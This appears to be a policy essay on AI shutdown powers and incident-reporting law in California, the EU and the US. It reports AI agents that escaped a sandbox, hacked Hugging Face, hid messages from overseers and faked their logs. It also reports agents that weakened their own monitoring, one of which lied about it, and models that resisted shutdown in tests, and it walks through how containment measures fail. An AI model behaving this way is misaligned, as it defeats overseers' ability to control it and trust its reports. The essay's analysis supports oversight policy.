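Two years after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom returned to its central idea in an executive order. He signed it on 18 September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and attacked other organisations' computers. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that the order gave the Government Operations Agency and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. The recommendations had to cover how to require a kill switch, how to have outsiders evaluate models and verify companies' safety frameworks, and which further incidents companies should report.

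California Governor Gavin Newsom's order did not itself require any company to build an off switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). A governor can direct state agencies, but needs the legislature to require this of private companies.

The agencies' report, which Newsom released on 18 November, goes further than SB 1047 did. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends that companies develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It also recommends a power to cap the use of AI to develop more capable AI. Such a cap would slow the creation of new models but leave existing ones running.

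*Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters report republished by Lost Coast Outpost, adds that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, which is a stronger duty than maintaining the ability. It also reports that the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Under the federal bill, Homeland Security could give an order as soon as it determined that an incident had occurred, even to a company that was already dealing with it.

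For now, all of this is advice. On 26 November, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026), Newsom was considering a special session of the legislature but had not called one. He had less than six weeks left in office. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with them to write "real shutdown authority into law".

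Congress could limit what California does. The FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which several of the agencies' other recommendations cover. Broadband Breakfast's account of the bill doesn't list shutdown among the barred subjects, so the shutdown part of the plan might still be allowed. One of the sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal law.

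The table compares the powers to stop an AI system. It leaves out SB 53 and Montana's act because neither requires anyone to be able to stop one.

| Instrument | What stops | Who decides | Trigger | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | One high-risk system, in a safe state | The person overseeing it | That person's judgment | Law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
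| AI Act, Article 26(5) | One deployer's use of a high-risk system | The deployer | Reason to consider that the system may present a risk | Law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 20 | Sale or use of a high-risk product | The provider | Reason to consider that the product breaks the Act | Law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 79 | Sale or use of an AI system, first in one country and then across the EU | The market surveillance authority | A risk and a breach of the Act | Law; usable now against banned practices, later against high-risk systems |
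| AI Act, Article 93 | Availability of a general-purpose model in the EU | The European Commission | Necessity; no specific event | Law; applies since August 2026 |
| California's SB 1047 | Training and every copy the developer controls | The developer | Conditions in the developer's own protocol | Vetoed in 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Anything from single accounts to the whole system | Homeland Security, for emergency orders | A covered incident that has already occurred | Federal bill in committee |
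| Recommendations under Newsom's order | A developer's model | The developer, or the state if the developer refuses | An emergency | Proposal; no bill yet |

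## Whether a shutdown can work, and who should order it

Legislators can require a company to build an off switch, but the switch prevents harm only if someone notices the fault in time and stopping the system does less harm than letting it run. Whoever receives the shutdown order must also control every copy of the system, and the system must shut down when instructed.

Faults can go unnoticed even when nothing hides them. Suppose a hospital's triage system, which decides how soon each emergency patient sees a doctor, starts ranking heart attacks too low. The first deaths may look like the result of a busy night. AI agents can also hide what they do. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face and at times tried to cover their tracks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026).

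### Who controls the copies

A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can stop it, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it suspended two models for all users. But no developer can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Governments also have trouble enforcing shutdowns on servers abroad. In September 2026 the British government rejected calls for a kill switch, as Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. A British shutdown order might have cut off users in Britain, but it could hardly have stopped a model in an American data centre.

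Developers can lose control even of models whose weights they never publish. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical mid-sized firm that licenses such a model, trains it further into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data centre space. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but doesn't let the developer switch off the agent. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting payments. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

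Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an escaped system as a ladder, which ends with the crudest and costliest.

| Response | Who carries it out | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or deployer | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect the system and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud company | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
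| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on hardware the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the data centre | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, or nobody can reach it |
| Force network companies to disconnect the site | Internet carriers and exchanges | They miss one connection, or the legal powers prove unsuitable |
| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

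Cutting a data centre's power is a poor last resort for stopping an AI system. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully do it fast enough. Data centres can also keep running on backup power, as they did in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. If the companies involved won't act voluntarily, a court order is more realistic, but it takes time, and officials must first find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so an escaped system could be at any of many small sites. Colgan and colleagues also assume that the system can't quickly move to other computers. If it can, cutting the power is unlikely to work.

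Legislators can close part of this gap by putting duties on the companies that own the hardware, as California's SB 1047 would have done. Those duties don't help when someone runs downloaded weights on their own machines, so a developer that publishes its weights has to find dangerous faults before release.

### Whether the system complies

Several leading models have acted to avoid shutdown in tests. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* mentions a Berkeley study in which seven models did so.

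On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown by authorised people. Gibson (2026) explains in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that any AI system to which a model delegates work must also honour shutdown instructions. Without that rule, stopping a model would achieve little if the systems working for it carried on. Microsoft opened the draft to public comment for six weeks and plans to use a revised version to guide the development of its models from 2027.

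Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the company would train its models on the code. Training can make a model more likely to accept shutdown but can't guarantee that it will, so a good off switch should work without the model's cooperation. The legal scholars Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen imagine a rogue AI that has changed its servers' passwords and locked out the people in charge (*An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*, Washington Examiner, 2026). A technician inside the data centre could still disconnect the machines, but only if someone had already identified them and given the technician permission.

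### When stopping does more harm

Suppose the hospital's staff notice a strange pattern in the triage system's rankings, which may be a fault or a coincidence. If they switch the system off, nurses will have to sort patients by hand, which is slower and leads to 2 more injuries a day than a working system would. If the system is faulty and they leave it on, it causes 40 injuries a day.

| Extra injuries a day | Fault is real | No fault |
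|---|---|---|
| Switch the system off | 2 | 2 |
| Keep it running | 40 | 0 |

Let C be the cost of stopping, H the harm from a real fault, and p the probability that the fault is real. Stopping costs C whether or not the fault is real, while continuing causes p × H of harm on average. The hospital should therefore stop when p is greater than C/H, which here is 2/40, or 5%.

If the staff think there is a 10% chance of a fault, keeping the system on causes an average of 4 injuries a day, twice as many as switching it off, so they should switch it off even though it is probably working properly. A hospital that follows this rule will have many false alarms, and managers who treat each one as a mistake will teach their staff to wait too long to switch systems off.

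Delay adds to the harm. A real fault injures about 1.7 people an hour, so about 10 people are injured if staff spend six hours looking for someone with the authority to stop the system. Sorting by hand for those six hours would lead to an average of 0.5 injuries.

A slow restart has the opposite effect, because it increases the harm from a false alarm. Suppose tests take one day to show whether the fault is real, but a system that has been off needs three more days of checks before it can run again. A false alarm then leads to four days of sorting by hand, which causes 8 injuries. If the fault is real, the repair takes the same time whether or not the hospital stopped the system early, so stopping early only reduces the first day's injuries from 40 to 2. If p is the probability that the fault is real, the hospital should stop the system when 40p is greater than 2p + 8(1 − p), or when p is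 above about 17%. A hospital that can restart its system quickly can therefore justify stopping it on weaker evidence.

The harm may also grow with time. If an agent has broken into 10 organisations and the number doubles every six hours, it will have broken into 2,560 after two days. Waiting for better evidence is then far more dangerous than with the triage system.

The hospital can estimate C from its own records. Nobody knows C for a general-purpose model that thousands of businesses use, because nobody has a full list of what the model does for them. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a shutdown could disrupt work around the world.

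### Waymo's cars on the freeway

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had to make such a decision about robotaxis. Driverless cars run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, had repeatedly driven into construction zones on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area. A widely shared video also showed one trying to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted.

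On 11 November the department found that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. The cars could still use other streets, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026).

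Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide, although the order applied only in California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas affected: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo had already paused freeway rides once in 2026 because of safety problems. On city streets, its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

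Fortune also reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If the same is true on freeways, the ban moves passengers to more dangerous drivers.

Suppose Waymo's passengers travelled a million freeway miles a week, and human drivers have one injury crash for every two million such miles. Over a year, human drivers would have 26 injury crashes in that distance, and Waymo's cars about 5. If human drivers took over all these trips, the ban would lead to about 21 more injury crashes a year. It would reduce harm overall only if it prevented more harm than that near roadworks. This is possible, because a car that enters a closed lane at full speed could kill several workers, while many injury crashes cause little more than bruises.

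The 82% figure can't settle the question because it is an average. Most of the miles behind it were probably on city streets, since Waymo offered freeway rides in only some of its areas. A driver can be excellent on average and still be dangerous near roadworks. The average also hides who bears the risk, as an average did for the emergency callers who speak the local language poorly. Here the risk falls partly on road crews, who, unlike Waymo's passengers, didn't choose to take it.

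If a system may be safer than its replacement, a flat prohibition would probably do more harm than good. Taking all of Waymo's cars off the road, for example, would send many passengers to human drivers, and the hospitals' diagnostic system presents the same problem. Under a proportionate version of the do-no-harm principle, regulators compare the system with what people will use instead, and stop only the part that is dangerous.

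California's ban largely fits this approach, because it left the cars on city streets, where they have the most experience. A narrower ban, covering only stretches of freeway with scheduled roadworks, would have required complete lists of roadworks and cars that followed them reliably, and the department had just seen the cars repeatedly enter closures. The ban is reasonable as a temporary measure, but it will become harder to justify if it continues after Waymo has shown that it has fixed the problem, since every extra week may add crashes by human drivers.

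### Who decides, what stops, and when

The Waymo order came from a regulator that already issued the company's permits and knew exactly what it wanted to stop. An order against a frontier model would be much less straightforward. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use the proposed kill switches, what they would shut off, and when that would be justified.

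It is hard to say who should decide because no single party knows everything that matters. The provider of the triage system has the logs and can best judge how likely a fault is, while the hospital knows how sorting patients by hand would affect care. Both may also have too little reason to count the harm to everyone else. Suppose stopping the system costs the provider €1 million a day in revenue. If the fault is real and the system keeps running, the provider expects to pay only €4 million a day in damages, because many victims will never sue. The provider then saves money by waiting until it is 25% sure of a fault, although the hospital's patients would be better off if it stopped the system at 5%.

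A government can correct for this, but officials have biases too. The public will blame them for a disaster they failed to prevent, and will probably never hear about the two patients a day who are injured because nurses are sorting by hand. Officials may therefore stop systems too readily. The best arrangement is probably for the people closest to the system to stop it first, and for the government to step in when they can't or won't. California's agencies recommended something similar in November 2026, with a state power for cases where a company refuses to act.

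The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein sees the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models as a warning. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), he argues that the US government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it.

Supporters of a kill-switch law can cite the same case to argue that if the government will stop models anyway, it should have rules for doing so. Roll Call reports that Ted Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process". Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, adds that no current law guarantees that the makers of the most powerful models can shut them down. This is a good argument for requiring makers to be able to stop a model, but it doesn't show that Homeland Security should decide when to stop one.

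What an order should stop depends on the incident. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that a network company can block a single internet address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking that person's access may be enough. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broader measures at once. Before giving an order, officials need to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

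Few of the proposals deal with these practical questions. Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide on a shutdown and neglecting how to carry it out. This is a more serious weakness than any doubt about which department should be in charge, because an official with full legal authority can do little without knowing which data centre to call.

The C/H rule sets a threshold for when a shutdown is justified, but it does not work for the most extreme risks. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. If a shutdown would kill 100 people and a real fault would kill all 8 billion, the rule justifies a shutdown once the probability of a real fault exceeds one in 80 million. Nobody can tell a probability that small from zero, so an official could use the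 rule to justify almost any shutdown. A law should therefore also require evidence of a particular fault. Lieu and Moran's bill goes further and requires that an incident has already happened. A failed safety test would be a better minimum, because it is specific evidence and may be available before anyone is hurt.

Bambauer and Nguyen object that a mandatory kill switch would cause a disaster. This could happen if power companies and hospitals depend on the model. But servers also fail by accident, so a hospital that can't cope without its AI provider for a day already has a safety problem. Shutdown laws would make the problem more urgent. A government that wants the power to stop a model should first find out which essential services would fail without it.

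### Safeguards on a shutdown order

Stock exchanges have long used emergency stops. In the United States, trading normally pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20%, the market closes for the day. The 7% rule halted trading on four days in March 2020. In 2021, an industry working group that included the exchanges concluded that the pauses appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. However, the exchanges were judging their own rules, and the index still finished 12% down on one of those days.

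China's regulators suspended their stock market circuit breaker after four trading days. Under the rule, which took effect in January 2016, exchanges paused trading when an index of large companies fell 5% and closed for the day when it fell 7%. The market closed early on 4 January and again on 7 January, when trading lasted less than half an hour. Investors apparently hurried to sell before the market could close, which made prices fall faster.

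An AI shutdown differs from a trading halt, because an exchange can stop all trading in one place and a 15-minute pause doesn't leave patients without care. But the Chinese case shows that people react when they expect a stop. If a company's customers think the government is about to shut down a model, some may rush to move their work elsewhere, or to copy the model if they can. A government should therefore prefer clear triggers that ordinary fluctuations rarely set off.

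American trading pauses end automatically, but the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't require shutdown orders to. Congress could make each order lapse after 72 hours unless officials renew it with fresh evidence. This would limit the damage from a mistaken order. But a harmful system could restart because someone missed a deadline, so renewing an order should be quick when the evidence still supports it.

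*Court review* gives companies stronger protection against abuse, but if a judge had to approve every order beforehand and took two days, the fast-spreading agent would already be in 2,560 organisations. Courts should therefore review emergency orders afterwards, within days and without the company having to ask. When officials want to keep a model off for months, a judge has time to decide first.

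*Staged restriction* reduces the harm caused by stopping a system. Suppose the triage system's suspected fault affects only patients with chest pain. If nurses sort just those patients by hand, the injuries caused by stopping may fall from 2 a day to 0.2. The possible harm from the fault is still 40 injuries, so the hospital should act once the probability of a fault exceeds 0.5%. Staged restriction is less suitable for an agent that is evading control, because a small first step could give it time to copy itself elsewhere.

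*Drills* help whether a shutdown order is right or mistaken. A hospital that regularly practises sorting patients by hand might halve the injuries caused by stopping to 1 a day, which would lower its threshold to 2.5%. A drill at a data centre could reveal that the emergency contact has left the company, or that the backup generators start as soon as someone cuts the power.

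## Which events count as reportable incidents

Real failures expose weaknesses that drills miss, but outsiders can learn from a company's failure only if somebody reports it. A company must report a failure only if it fits a legal definition, and definitions vary. As of July 2025, there was no consensus on what counts as an AI "incident", according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

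Suppose software that prioritizes emergency calls ranks a call about a heart attack last, and the caller dies. The next day it makes the same mistake, but a dispatcher notices in time and the caller recovers. The second event is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Most laws require a report only for the first event, even though the fault is the same.

### Five definitions

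The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an *AI incident* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the OECD's list of harms: injury or damage to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. If an event could plausibly lead to such harm but has not yet done so, the OECD calls it an *AI hazard*. The caller's death is therefore an incident, and the near miss is a hazard.

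The AI Incident Database has a single category for any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The word "alleged" suits a database whose editors work from news reports and can't investigate each one. It would work less well in a law, because a company could be fined for failing to report a rumour.

Under Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act, a *serious incident* is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

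- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The near miss is not a serious incident, but the region may still have to report it, because Article 26(5) requires the region to inform the authorities when a system may present a risk. EU law therefore requires some near misses with high-risk AI systems to be reported, though as risks rather than as incidents.

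California's SB 53 uses the term *critical safety incident* for four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

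Only the clause on deception covers events that have not yet hurt anyone. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, legislators narrowed some of the categories in an earlier version of the bill to cover only events that cause harm.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had its own definition, based on the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. It also covered certain events that gave demonstrable evidence of an *increased risk* of such a disaster, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. The amended act adopts California's definition instead, so a single injury can now be enough, but many of those warning signs no longer have to be reported. Illinois uses essentially the same definition as California, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

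| Definition | Does possible harm count? | Link between AI and harm | Minimum severity | System or model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, AI incident | No | Direct or indirect | None | System |
| OECD, AI hazard | Yes, if harm is plausible | Direct or indirect | None | System |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | A system is "implicated" | None | System |
| EU, serious incident | No | Direct or indirect | Serious harm, except for breaches of rights | System |
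| California and New York, critical safety incident | Only for deception | Must result from or be caused by the event; indirect causes not mentioned | One bodily injury for loss of control or access to weights; otherwise catastrophic harm or risk | Frontier model |

The last column causes a difficulty in the EU because the Act defines serious incidents as failures of an AI *system*, yet providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must also report them. If a hospital's diagnostic system misses a tumour because of a fault in the language model inside it, the company that built the system can see the missed tumour, but the model's provider may see only ordinary requests.

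### The Commission's guidance on Article 73

Article 73 of the AI Act, which requires serious incidents with high-risk AI systems to be reported, gave the European Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance. The Commission published its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) eight weeks late and consulted on it until 7 November 2025. It does not seem to have finalised the guidance. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists it as a draft in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page updated after the July 2026 amendments. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) noted that the draft contained many placeholders, so the final version could differ considerably.

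The draft counts a system as an indirect cause of harm even when a person makes the final decision, as long as the system's output contributed to that decision. If the diagnostic system wrongly gives an all-clear and a doctor therefore sends the patient home, the system is still an indirect cause of any resulting harm. The draft also gives the examples of a bank that refuses a loan because of a flawed AI assessment and a recruitment tool that discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity. This is the right approach because companies sell most high-risk systems as aids to human decisions, and providers would rarely have to report anything if they could always blame the human.

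Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that the draft sets a different severity threshold for each outcome. Serious harm to health includes a hospital stay, an impairment (even a temporary one) and a serious psychological condition. Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the item for its purpose, and the damage should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. A disruption of infrastructure must be both serious, for example because it threatens lives, and irreversible, for example because a substation has to be rebuilt or patient records are permanently lost.

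The Act counts a disruption of infrastructure as a serious incident only if it is both serious and irreversible, which leaves out some alarming events. Suppose an AI system cuts off a city's electricity for six hours and hospitals barely keep their patients alive on backup power. If the power then returns and nothing is broken, the disruption was serious but not irreversible, so it is not a serious incident unless someone was badly hurt or another listed harm occurred.

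Other EU laws narrow the duty further. Where a sector already has equivalent reporting rules, the AI Act requires providers of Annex III systems to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The same applies to medical devices, so providers report a missed tumour under medical-device law. But if an AI system that manages the power supply discriminates against poor neighbourhoods, its provider must report that under the AI Act, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025).

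#### Only large-scale infringements?

The most debatable choice in the Commission's draft is to require providers to report an infringement of fundamental rights only if it significantly interferes with rights under the EU Charter on a large scale. The examples are a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender, credit scoring that excludes people with certain names or from certain neighbourhoods, and biometric identification that frequently misidentifies people of a particular background.

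The Act contains no such condition. It uses the word "serious" in the clauses on health, infrastructure, property and the environment, but not in the clause on rights. Article 73 also has a separate term, "widespread infringement", for certain breaches that harm people in several member states, so the drafters could have made the rights clause depend on scale if they had wanted to.

The final guidance should require a report when an infringement is grave *or* affects many people. The Commission can reply that the defined term is "serious incident", which excludes trivial breaches. Without a threshold, a provider might have to report every unlawfully stored email address, and Taylor Wessing (2025) calls the threshold high. But an infringement can be serious even if it affects only one person. Suppose the police hold an innocent man in a cell for two days because a face-recognition system confused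 him with someone else. This gravely interferes with his liberty, yet under the draft it looks like a one-off case that nobody has to report. Until a court rules, a cautious provider would report the arrest anyway, because the guidance will not bind judges.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The best-known test of these definitions is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. The models escaped from an isolated test environment onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

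Outside investigators later found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Nobody was physically hurt.

#### California

On 10 August an official from California's emergency services office told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. This is clearly correct for three of the law's four clauses, because the attack caused no injuries and no catastrophe.

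The clause on deception is harder to dismiss. According to KQED, OpenAI had no duty to report partly because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation it was running. But the exclusion appears only in the deception clause, and it covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, so the exclusion probably does not apply when agents fake their logs during the test.

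The remaining question is whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased risk of a catastrophe, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. It arguably did, since hundreds of agents evaded their developer's control, attacked a real company and hid what they had done. The counterargument is that the agents were trying to get the answers to a test and did not come close to causing a catastrophe. The state's official gave his view before the investigators published their report in late August, so he may not have known the full extent of the deception.

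State Senator Scott Wiener believes that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. He is probably right, because the bill would have required reports of incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and its list of such incidents included a model acting autonomously without a user's request. OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill, but since the attack they have called for strengthening SB 53.

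#### The European Union

OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, which judged the information insufficient and opened an investigation. Commentators disagree about whether OpenAI had to report it. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether OpenAI had a duty to report, because the attack arguably led to none of the four outcomes in the Act's definition of a serious incident.

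The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models support a duty to report because they include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, does the same for serious breaches. However, neither document can add a fifth outcome to the four in the Act, so a court would want to know which of those had occurred. The most likely is an infringement of rights, if the agents accessed users' personal data in breach of data protection law. When the attack became public, it was still unclear whether they had taken any customer data. Damage to Hugging Face's systems might also count as serious harm to property, although a company can usually restore its servers from a backup.

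Small changes to the facts would weaken the case for reporting. If the agents had broken into a company that stored no personal data, and their developer, like Meta, had not signed the code, the developer could argue that the Commission's view isn't binding and that nothing on the Act's list had happened. If all the models were unreleased, it could also cite the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI said the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model.

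Such doubts already affect what officials learn. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. According to the article, the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to be reportable.

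### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI thought the behaviour might be a "benign" excess of persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

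Nobody was hurt, so under California law only the deception clause could apply. The agent that did not lie about its actions seems to fall outside that clause. It subverted the monitoring by weakening it, but the clause also requires deceptive techniques, and misreading an instruction is not deception.

The other agent's conduct comes closer to a reportable incident. Its denial was false, and there is no indication that OpenAI was running an evaluation designed to provoke lies. A lawyer for the company could object that the agent lied only after weakening the monitoring, so it did not use deception *to* subvert anything. This objection is weak because, if engineers believe the denial, the monitoring stays impaired for longer and the lie has helped to subvert it.

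Whether the case is reportable probably depends on the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 doesn't specify how large an increase is material or what to compare it with. Suppose a developer estimated the chance of a catastrophe from its models at 1 in 10,000 a year before the lie and 1 in 5,000 after it. The estimate has doubled but risen by only 0.01 percentage points. An engineer who attributes the lie to benign over-persistence might not change the estimate at all.

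Based on the public facts, OpenAI could reasonably decide that it had no duty to report either case. The clause is flawed because a company has to report only if it concludes that its own model has become more dangerous, and it must make that judgment when it can't explain what the model did. Legislators could instead require a report whenever a frontier model deceives its developer about safety monitoring outside a test for deception, and leave the state to assess the risk. The AI Kill Switch Act similarly counts a system concealing an action from a monitoring mechanism as an incident, whatever the risk.

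The EU's definition covers neither case, because neither led to any of the four outcomes.

### A small disadvantage for thousands of people

The hiring tool from the section on risk assessment presents the opposite problem, because it does cause harm but hardly any to each person. Even after the provider's corrections, a gap of two percentage points means that the 10,000 minority applicants get about 200 fewer interviews a year.

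If the gap is unlawful discrimination because the provider could have closed it at little cost, the tool infringes obligations that protect fundamental rights. That is enough to make it a serious incident under the Act's own wording. The Commission's draft adds that the interference must be significant and on a large scale. Ten thousand people is a large scale, but it is unclear whether the interference is significant. Each applicant's chance of an interview is two percentage points lower. This means 200 people have lost an interview, which may matter a great deal to them, though nobody can tell which 200. The draft's main example is a tool that *excludes* candidates by ethnicity, while this tool excludes no one outright.

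A second obstacle is that the Act requires an "incident or malfunctioning", and the tool is working exactly as it did in the tests before sale. The provider knew about the gap and judged it acceptable. To report it as a serious incident, the provider would have to declare that judgment wrong.

The employers who use the tool are also unlikely to notice the gap. Suppose ten employers each receive 1,000 applications a year from each group. At any one employer, the expected difference of 2 percentage points has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so it could easily be chance. Across all ten, the standard error falls to about 0.5 points, which makes the gap clear. Only someone who pools the data, normally the provider, can find it.

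Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether to count one incident or thousands when one model's harm is spread over many people or many deployments. For the hiring tool, it may be better not to count incidents at all. A death happens on a particular day and should be reported quickly, but a gap of two points has no date, so an authority would learn more from yearly reports of the tool's selection rates for each group. If the gap suddenly widened to ten points after an update, that would be an event the provider should report at once.

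The tool's unlawful gap would be an AI incident under the OECD's definition, and the AI Incident Database could include it as soon as someone alleged it. It would not be a critical safety incident under California's definition, because it causes no bodily injury and falls far short of a catastrophe.

### The dispute over near misses

The Hugging Face attack and the two monitoring cases did not kill or injure anyone, but they revealed weaknesses that could matter more next time. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and a company's internal use of its models. It points out that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, hacked companies and government evaluators.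 According to Fischer and Presta, when Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

#### Why report events that hurt nobody

Near misses are usually much more frequent than accidents, so people can learn from them sooner. Suppose a fault causes one serious accident every five years and 20 near misses a year, and a company introduces a safeguard that halves both rates. Over the next two years, the authority should receive about 20 near-miss reports instead of 40, which would be good evidence that the safeguard works. There would probably be no accident in those two years with or without the safeguard, so accident reports alone would not show whether it works.

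In an example from aviation, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington in the autumn of 1974 misunderstood an instruction and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, on 1 December, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

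Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system that American pilots, air traffic controllers and others can use to report such events. NASA removes the names before it shares what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, waives its penalty for someone who broke a rule by accident and reported it within ten days. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports in a typical year.

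It is hard to say how many crashes these reports have prevented, because flying became safer for other reasons too. After the TWA crash, for instance, the FAA required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they fly too close to the ground. The crash itself is stronger evidence than the later statistics, because one particular warning could have saved 92 people if it had reached the right crew.

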